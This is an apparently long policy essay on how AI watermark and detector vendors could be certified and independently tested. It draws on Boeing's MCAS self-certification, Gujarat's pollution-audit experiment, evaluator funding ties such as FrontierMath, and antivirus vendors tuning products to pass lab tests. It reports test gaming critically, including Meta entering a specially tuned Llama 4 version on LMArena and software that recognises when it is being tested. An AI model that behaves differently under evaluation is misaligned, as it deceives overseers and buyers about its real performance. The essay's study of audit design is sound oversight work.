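The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to inspect designs and approve documents on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first when they act for it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

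The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed and showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

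Boeing had strong reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the new model, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and that Boeing considered the result potentially catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

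Those employees were not necessarily dishonest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Putting qualified people in charge of certification does not help much if the managers who control their careers are also responsible for delivering the aircraft.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it at the large manufacturers and assigns its own advisers to them. It must examine new and safety-critical features itself before it delegates them, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. In 2019 the FAA also took over the final inspection of each new MAX. It began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. So even after 346 deaths, the regulator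 returned some of the work to the manufacturer, while watching it more closely.

### Workado and a penalty without a fine

Of these cases, Workado's is the closest to that of a watermark vendor. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for its AI detector while also selling AI writing tools. The FTC announced a settlement with the company in April 2025 and made it final in August. Workado had to support future claims with evidence, tell customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for several years, but it did not have to pay anything. If it breaks the order, it can face civil penalties of up to about $53,000 per violation.

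Any customer could have cheaply exposed this claim by testing the software on a couple of hundred blog posts. But a vendor can still safely make a claim that anyone can test if nobody tests it, or if those who do have no audience. Even after the FTC acted, the company kept whatever it had earned from the claim. Small vendors of detection software who read the settlement will have learned that a first exaggeration leads mainly to legal fees and embarrassment.

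### Why let makers certify at all

Outside certification is slow and expensive, and the maker usually knows the product best. After the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, the acting head of the FAA told the Senate that ending delegation to manufacturers would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his own agency's practice, but even a fraction of that would be a lot to spend on checking routine parts that rarely cause trouble.

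AI companies also change their products much faster than Boeing does. A vendor may launch several models a year and adjust its detection threshold between launches. If an outside body took three months to approve each change, vendors would either leave known faults unfixed or deploy new models with an old detector. According to the European Commission, about half of the Code's first 190 or so signatories were small, recently founded companies. Many of these could not afford an audit for every release, and if only large companies such as Google could afford to comply, buyers would have fewer detectors to choose from.

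The lack of recognised benchmarks is another argument for internal testing at this stage, because an outside certifier would have no agreed standard to apply. The vendor can at least test the cases its own engineers know are difficult, such as heavily edited answers or languages with little training data. These tests are necessary whoever signs the certificate.

American car safety shows how self-certification can work on a large scale. The government publishes detailed standards, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, without needing official approval before sale. But the regulator buys cars from ordinary dealers and crash-tests them, and it can force a manufacturer to recall a defective model at its own expense. The manufacturer's word is acceptable because there is a published test, others can run it on the product customers get, and failure leads to an expensive remedy.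 The EU Code provides such a remedy to some extent, but it doesn't yet have a published test, and it hardly provides for others to test text detectors as customers get them.

### Which claims a vendor can certify

Self-certification suits claims whose errors come to light quickly. If a kettle doesn't boil, its owner knows the same day. The fault in MCAS appeared only when a sensor failed in flight, and a missed watermark may never be noticed. When errors are slow to appear, cheap outside testing can help, because a tester can trigger them on purpose rather than wait for them. The real manufacturers in Energy Star faced the possibility of such tests, and they mostly told the truth.

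How much evidence to demand also depends on who a mistake would hurt and whether the harm can be undone. A platform that wrongly labels a holiday photograph as AI-made can remove the label. A university can readmit a student it expelled because of a false positive, but the student has still lost a year. A regulator can therefore tolerate mistakes in most image labels that would be unacceptable in a disciplinary hearing, even if both use the same detector.

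| Vendor's claim | Do errors show quickly? | Can outsiders test it cheaply? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files leave the generator with a valid signed record | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The public checker recognises the firm's own images | Seldom | Yes | Often |
| The public checker almost never flags real photographs | Sometimes | Only with thousands of files | Often |
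| The closed text detector rarely flags human writing | Only to the person accused | No | Often not |
| The watermark cannot identify a customer | No | No | No |

A vendor can reasonably certify the first two claims itself. The next two are acceptable on the vendor's word if outsiders can and do run large tests. A regulator or buyer should want someone else's evidence before relying on the last two. This order does not depend on how honest a vendor seems or how good its record is.

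### What a false certificate costs

A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most 3% of that, or €300 million, for breaking Article 50. Suppose it certifies a detector that it knows falls well short of the requirements, and has a 5% chance of being caught and fined the maximum. The expected fine is €15 million, or about 13 hours of the company's sales.

If the false certificate brings in €50 million in profit, from new contracts or from generator customers who would have left over a stronger watermark, the company comes out €35 million ahead on average. It would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum rose above one in six. The expected cost is probably less than 5% of the maximum, because authorities must keep fines proportionate and may reduce them for firms that follow the Code. If the fine were a quarter of the maximum, the expected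 cost would be €3.75 million.

Jarovsky explains that the fine for small and medium-sized firms, and now also for the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, is capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A detection start-up with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. If the chance of that fine is 5%, the expected cost is €15,000, which is less than the price of a booth at many trade fairs. There are good reasons not to bankrupt small companies over a marking rule, but a buyer should not count on the fine to keep a small supplier honest.

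The fine for lying to the authority can be smaller than the fine for breaking the rule. Article 99 of the AI Act sets a separate cap for giving misleading information in reply to an authority's request, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €100 million, a third of the cap for failing to mark its content properly. An authority that discovers both offences could punish both, but the smaller fine may not deter a company that expects its lie to hide the first offence.

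Exposure can cost a company business as well as a fine. If the lost business came to €1 billion, the expected cost at a 5% chance of exposure would rise from €15 million to €65 million, which is more than the €50 million the certificate earned. A well-known vendor may therefore have more to fear from losing business than from the fine.

Raising the chance of exposure increases both costs and is easier than raising the fine. A higher cap on fines would need legislation, but an authority can already insist that signatories honour their promise of unlimited access for researchers. If wider testing raised the chance of being caught from 5% to 50%, the expected fine for the same company would rise from €15 million to €150 million.

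This arithmetic assumes that someone at the company does it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The whole crisis cost it around $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training. The people who played down MCAS were probably thinking about a delivery date and a promise to airlines, not the possibility of two crashes. A heavy penalty can deter a firm that plans to cheat, but it does much less to stop one that has persuaded itself that its product works.

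## Choosing who tests and who pays the tester

When a vendor's own certificate isn't enough, someone else has to test the countermeasure. The vendor is the obvious one to pay for the test, because it has the money and gains the most from a good result. It usually picks the tester too, but a regulator can let the vendor pay without letting it choose who does the testing.

### Six sources of money

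If the tested firm pays, the tester gets its fee easily and the firm has a reason to cooperate. Much certification works this way, and vendors also pay for much of antivirus testing. But even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a tester that reports bad news may not get the next contract. A vendor can also talk to several testers and hire the one that seems most likely to report a good result.

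A school or newspaper that pays for a test before buying a detector wants to know whether the detector works. But once one school has paid, the others can use the result for free, so each has a reason to wait. Sharing the cost helps, since 200 universities could split a €100,000 test for €500 each. A buyer also becomes less neutral after the purchase. A university that has already disciplined students because of a detector's results won't want to learn that the detector often flags human writing.

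Insurers are another possible payer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate tests. However, an insurer cares mainly about errors that lead to claims, such as a false accusation, which might end in a lawsuit. A missed watermark will rarely cost the insurer anything.

With a levy, every vendor pays into a fund and another body chooses the testers. If the 103 organisations that had signed the provider section of the EU Code by November split the cost of a €2 million-a-year testing programme equally, each would pay about €19,400 a year. That is a small sum for Google but a burden for a start-up. Charging by revenue would be fairer, but a few large firms would then supply most of the money and would probably ask for seats on the body that spends it.

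A government can pay for testing from taxes. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has between 21 and 50 people. But a government may go easy on a national champion or on a company whose software its ministries use, and an authority that enforces a marking rule has a reason to report that marking works.

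A foundation has no detector to sell, but it decides which questions get money. It may also be the tester's only large donor. The donations with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million since 2022, and about 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has long been Coefficient Giving's main backer, was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another of Epoch's donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round. There is no sign that either man has tried to influence Epoch's results, but AI philanthropy often has closer ties to the laboratories than it appears to.

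### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire and pay a tester comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Under the usual arrangement, the plant hired and paid the auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

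The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years in a row with the same client, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But among plants that reported a price, the average was 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

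Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

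- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of an average audit and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were the back-checks.
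- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and real pollution in both groups.

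Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
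| Particle readings in that range according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

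The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audit visits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board took its most severe measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

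The evidence on pollution is weaker than that on reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference between the groups. The researchers checked these plants' records and think the readings are genuine. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

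### Which parts did the work

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks auditors, they can take a higher fee without doing the work. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win business, even when someone rechecks part of their work. An auditor assigned at random still can't afford to take measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

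Two comparisons suggest that individual parts of the new rules had an effect. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after one of their plants had a surprise back-check. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have contributed.

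Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But in 2019, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reported that officials were still only scrutinising the audit reports and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The state has therefore been running a version of the reform that the experiment did not test. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but changed nothing.

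### What a few rechecks can catch

Back-checks can catch false findings with only a small sample. Suppose that 10% of an auditor's findings are false and someone rechecks 20 of them at random. Each has a 90% chance of being true, so the chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The rechecker therefore has an 88% chance of catching at least one false finding. In general, if a share *q* of the findings is false, *n* rechecks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

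| Share of findings that are false | Chance that 20 rechecks catch one | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

The number of rechecks needed doesn't depend on how many findings the auditor has made. About 29 are enough to expose an auditor who falsifies a tenth of their findings, whether they have made 500 or 50,000. Rechecking is poor at catching an auditor who falsifies findings only rarely, but such an auditor also does less damage.

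At Gujarat's 20% recheck rate, an auditor who invents one reading will probably get away with it, but one who invents five has a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

These figures assume that the auditor can't predict which findings will be rechecked, and that a recheck always detects a false finding. If rechecks detect false findings only half the time, the chance that 20 rechecks catch an auditor whose findings are 10% false drops from 88% to 64%.

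An honest recheck of an AI detector can also differ from the original audit by chance. If an auditor reports that a detector found 80% of 500 marked passages, a second tester with 500 new passages could get 75% or 85%. Running the saved passages through the same version of the detector should reproduce the original scores, so any difference needs an explanation. But rerunning them won't expose an auditor who chose easy passages, so a good back-check would repeat some of the old passages and add some new ones.

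### What would carry over to AI

Back-checks would carry over best. In one respect they would work better than in Gujarat, because a saved passage doesn't change between tests the way pollution can in the ten days between an audit and a back-check. A regulator would need to require the vendor in advance to keep the old version of its detector running and give the second tester access to it.

A central pool would also be easy to copy. Setting the fee would be harder, because a test in 24 languages costs far more than one in English, and too low a fee would repeat the problem in Gujarat, where audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements. A fee per language and type of content would probably work better than a flat one.

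Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Many of their organisations specialise, so a random draw might send biosecurity experts to test a watermark. But measuring a detector's error rates takes more common skills, mainly statistics, programming and knowledge of the languages involved, so many university departments could do it.

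There are also more vendors to test than the few well-known ones. A regulator could assign testers at random to the many small firms that have signed the Code. For the few largest firms, it could choose testers from a short list of qualified candidates and keep them for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

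Ordinary independence rules are hard to apply in a small market. Auditing rules elsewhere often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its income. A tester with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so Brundage and colleagues think the limit for AI may have to be higher. Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members with shares take part if they disclose them.

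Paying testers for accuracy works only where there is a correct answer to compare their results with. A second tester can check a false-positive rate by measuring it again. But if an auditor concludes that a vendor's keys can't identify customers, a second auditor who reads the same documents may overlook the same hidden key.

Gujarat's system and the EU Code differ most in what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the pollution board could close them. The EU Code sets no maximum error rate, so an accurate report that a detector misses half of all marked text might have no consequence. If the EU does set a maximum, say 1% false positives, a regulator should be suspicious when many vendors report 0.9%.

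### Credit ratings and who buys them

Duflo and colleagues say recent American history counts against the idea that such reforms may be unnecessary in a market with few auditors, each with a valuable reputation to protect. Credit ratings are a good example, because three agencies dominate the business.

Until around 1970, investors paid for bond ratings by buying the rating agencies' manuals. The agencies then started charging the companies that issued the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying. A group of schools paying for a detector test would have the same problem.

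Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by Standard & Poor's, which issuers paid, and Egan-Jones, which investors paid. The ratings differed more where Standard & Poor's plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that the fees influenced its ratings, whereas a constant gap could have meant that Egan-Jones was too harsh.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that did so much damage in the 2008 financial crisis. They found that an internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The agency therefore had more accurate judgments available, but concern for its reputation was not enough to make it use them.

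In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. That made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment from an agency whose rating it disliked, but issuers could still take their next bond to a different agency.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought the fees could one day reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Enron collapsed that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen, which had shredded Enron documents, collapsed soon after.

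Capping one client's fees at 10% or 15% of an auditor's income would not have caught this conflict, because Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. They mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. To judge whether a tester depends on a client, a regulator should therefore ask how much the client's fees matter to the team doing the work, as well as to the whole organisation.

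The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of American public companies from selling those companies most services that would lead the auditors to audit their own work. The banned services include bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal auditing. An auditor can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, approves it beforehand. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and funded it mainly through a levy on public companies.

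Congress did not change the main arrangement, and the audited company still pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. There was also a case for moderation, since an auditor that advises a company may understand it better, and research has not consistently found worse audits where consulting fees were high.

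An AI tester would have a conflict like Andersen's if it had helped design the watermark, tuned the detector's threshold or advised the vendor on complying with the Code. A tester that sells its own forensic detector has a different conflict, because it gains if a rival's watermark does badly. A buyer should ask for a list of everything the tester has sold to the vendor in the past few years and anything it sells that competes with the vendor's products.

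### AI evaluators and the laboratories

Organisations that evaluate advanced AI models get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Companies take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so an evaluator that embarrasses one may not get access to its next model. This admission of weakness is more believable because some of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from the wider auditing that the paper recommends. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to stop depending on payment from the companies they audit, but don't recommend a particular alternative because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is among the few sources of it.

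Free access and computing credits also make evaluators dependent on the companies that provide them. METR said in 2025 that it accepted both from AI companies, but no payment for its evaluations. This removes the fee as a source of pressure, but an evaluator that needed $1 million of computing for a test would still find it hard to get elsewhere if the company stopped providing it.

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians and announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, and Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had never been told where the money came from.

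Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funder until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had promised orally, but not in writing, that it wouldn't train on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions except those for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it could have warned them all without naming OpenAI.

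In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that the holdout set was not really secret, because OpenAI would still see its questions. This is a fair objection, since a company that knows the questions can prepare for them even without the answers. But nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. It thought OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test.

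Epoch has since changed its practice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers to a newer collection of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* promises everyone the same terms, with no exclusive access. Epoch now publishes a list of clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In reply to doubts about such work, it says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a partner, and that it charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising the companies. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

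In June 2026 Epoch released corrections for errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Its client list shows that it audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI that year. A funder with a stake in the results may therefore also pay to make a test more accurate, and a test can contain many errors unrelated to who paid for it.

A laboratory can also buy the tester. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software checks AI systems for weaknesses such as leaking private data or obeying instructions hidden in a document. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using the software. Promptfoo was founded in 2024, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*.

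OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's testing software into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Promptfoo co-founder Ian Webster said joining OpenAI would speed up the work, and he is probably right, since a tester inside the firm can learn about new models earlier. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source version, so outsiders can still read its code and check whether it treats competitors fairly. But a bank that used Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic would now rely on a tool from one of the two. A buyer that depends on a testing firm should have a contract that lets it leave if a vendor takes over that firm.

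### Why disclosure is not a cure

The usual answer to all these ties is to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and doesn't require anyone to give up a client. It is supposed to lead readers to discount the advice by about the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested an amount to them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

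Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the advisers' increase. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 without disclosure, so disclosure left them worse off.

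The researchers give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some probably exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount what they said. Others may have felt that a little exaggeration was fair because the guesser had been warned.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge studies in which penalties, feedback or social norms reduced the harm. They argue that disclosure does best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious, though Cain is defending his own earlier result. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again and gave the advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI evaluators care about their reputations, but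 few compete for the same work.

A buyer would face much the same difficulty as the guessers, even though a technical report is very different from a jar of coins and professional testers have standards that students in a laboratory don't. If the buyer reads a report that gives a detection rate of 95%, with a note that the vendor paid for the test, the buyer can't tell whether the true rate is 95% or 70%. A back-check would provide a second measurement.

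Disclosure is more useful before the work starts, when people can still act on it. A buyer can look for a tester with different clients, and a tester that has to publish its client list may turn down a client that would cast doubt on its independence. If the FrontierMath mathematicians had known in 2024 that OpenAI would own their problems, some of them could have refused to write any.

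## Designing a test the vendor cannot tune for

An independent tester can still get a misleading result if the vendor prepares its product for the test. Outsiders have tested antivirus software since around 1990, longer than almost any other digital countermeasure, and some vendors found ways to do this. Their tricks, and how testers caught them, are a good guide to testing AI detectors.

### From shared lists to fresh threats

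Early antivirus tests mostly counted how many viruses from a fixed collection a product detected. Many testers used the WildList, which volunteers began compiling in 1993 from viruses found on real users' computers. Virus Bulletin, a British magazine that became a testing laboratory, launched its VB100 award in 1998 for products that detected every virus on the list without a false alarm on a set of clean files. The list stopped vendors from raising their scores by detecting viruses that users never encountered. But antivirus companies helped compile it and had the samples before the test, so a pass was poor evidence that a product could stop a new virus.

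A product could also detect a test because it differed from ordinary use. In 1997 McAfee accused a British competitor, Dr Solomon's, of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. The scanner searched more thoroughly once it had found several viruses, which rarely happens on a home computer but always happens on a tester's disk. There was a reasonable case for the feature, since an infected computer needs a closer search, but it also raised test scores above the detection rates most users would get.

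Malware soon multiplied too fast for any list to keep up. Testers could have created new viruses, but antivirus companies protested when the American magazine *Consumer Reports* commissioned 5,500 new variants for a test in 2006. Laboratories instead used threats that criminals had just released. AV-Comparatives' *Whole Product Dynamic “Real-World” Protection Test* (2015) describes one such test, which the Austrian laboratory ran with the University of Innsbruck and some state funding. The test exposed dozens of products to hundreds of web addresses a day, so vendors had little chance to see the samples beforehand.

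A product that blocks every file would score perfectly on detection, so AV-Comparatives also counted false alarms and listed them in reports such as its *False Alarm Test September 2015*. It also checked claims by some low-scoring vendors that the files they had missed were harmless or rare. In its *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test*, it noted that these vendors later added detection for such files, though often after a long delay.

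The laboratories published their results for free and earned much of their income from the vendors they tested, which put their independence at risk. NSS Labs, an American testing firm, found Microsoft's Internet Explorer more secure than Google's Chrome. Google objected that Microsoft had paid for the tests and that NSS had not used the latest version of Chrome, according to Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat*.

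### Products prepared for the laboratory

In April 2015 AV-Comparatives, Virus Bulletin and AV-TEST accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a product that behaved differently from the one its users had. Qihoo's software contained several detection engines. In every copy sent for testing, an engine licensed from Bitdefender was on and Qihoo's own engine was off. In the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets, it was the other way round. According to the joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, this setup gave users considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Some of the test copies came from parts of Qihoo's website that appeared to be public.

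Qihoo eventually confirmed to the laboratories that the settings differed. But South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company publicly denied sending them a different version and withdrew from their tests. Qihoo also argued that all Chinese antivirus firms adjusted their software for Western laboratories because Westerners behave differently online, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. That might justify selling a different product to Western customers, but it wouldn't justify giving a different version only to testers.

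Qihoo accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of cheating as well. The laboratories found markers with testers' names in both companies' products, but no evidence that the markers gave a significant advantage, and they accepted the companies' explanations.

Days later the testers did catch Tencent, in a different test that measured how much antivirus software slows a computer down. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's performance had improved significantly from one month to the next (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). It dropped sharply again when the testers renamed their tools, according to techpartner.news (*Second Chinese security vendor caught cheating*). The Register (2015) reported that Tencent's list of programs to skip seemed to change whenever the testers changed the types of application they tested. Tencent could follow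 the tests because its software sent data back to the company from every machine it ran on.

Anyone who obtained Qihoo's software the way its customers did could have discovered the special version. That precaution would not have caught Tencent, but changing the appearance of the test did. Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015) reports that the laboratories found Tencent's tuning in all recent public versions, so customers' copies had it too.

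Both kinds of tuning have appeared in other industries. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Testers had the same cars as customers, so the cheating was discovered only after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on real roads. In April 2025 Meta did something closer to what Qihoo had done. Its Llama 4 Maverick model took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in its announcement but didn't release. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

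The antivirus laboratories withdrew Qihoo's and Tencent's certifications for 2015 and promised stricter controls. Their test results were already far more useful than when lists were shared, because fresh threats are harder to prepare for and false-alarm counts expose products that block too much. The results are less useful for comparing the better products. Hawes (2015) reported in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 SP1 64-bit* that only a few products failed a certification round. Even in tests with live threats, most well-known products now block nearly everything, so a buyer often learns more from the false alarms.

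### AMTSO and the NSS Labs lawsuits

Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to agree on how to test anti-malware products. According to TechTarget, its stated purpose was to "improve the business conditions related to the development, use, testing and rating" of such products. It has more vendors than testers as members. Its standard requires a laboratory to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before a test, so that vendors can point out problems.

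NSS Labs argued that this was like giving vendors the answers beforehand. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to keep it from testing their products. NSS also criticised licence terms that forbid customers to test a product without the vendor's permission. TechTarget says CrowdStrike and many other vendors had adopted such terms.

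CrowdStrike had already quarrelled with NSS over the methods of a private test it had hired NSS to run. When NSS prepared a public report in 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to stop it, claiming that the testing was incomplete and used illegally obtained software. The court refused, as Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results* reports, and NSS gave CrowdStrike's product its lowest rating, "Caution". Two years later, in a confidential settlement, NSS retracted the result, admitted that it was incomplete and apologised. An apology given to end a lawsuit is weak evidence that the test was incomplete, but if it was, the dispute shows why vendors want to comment before publication.

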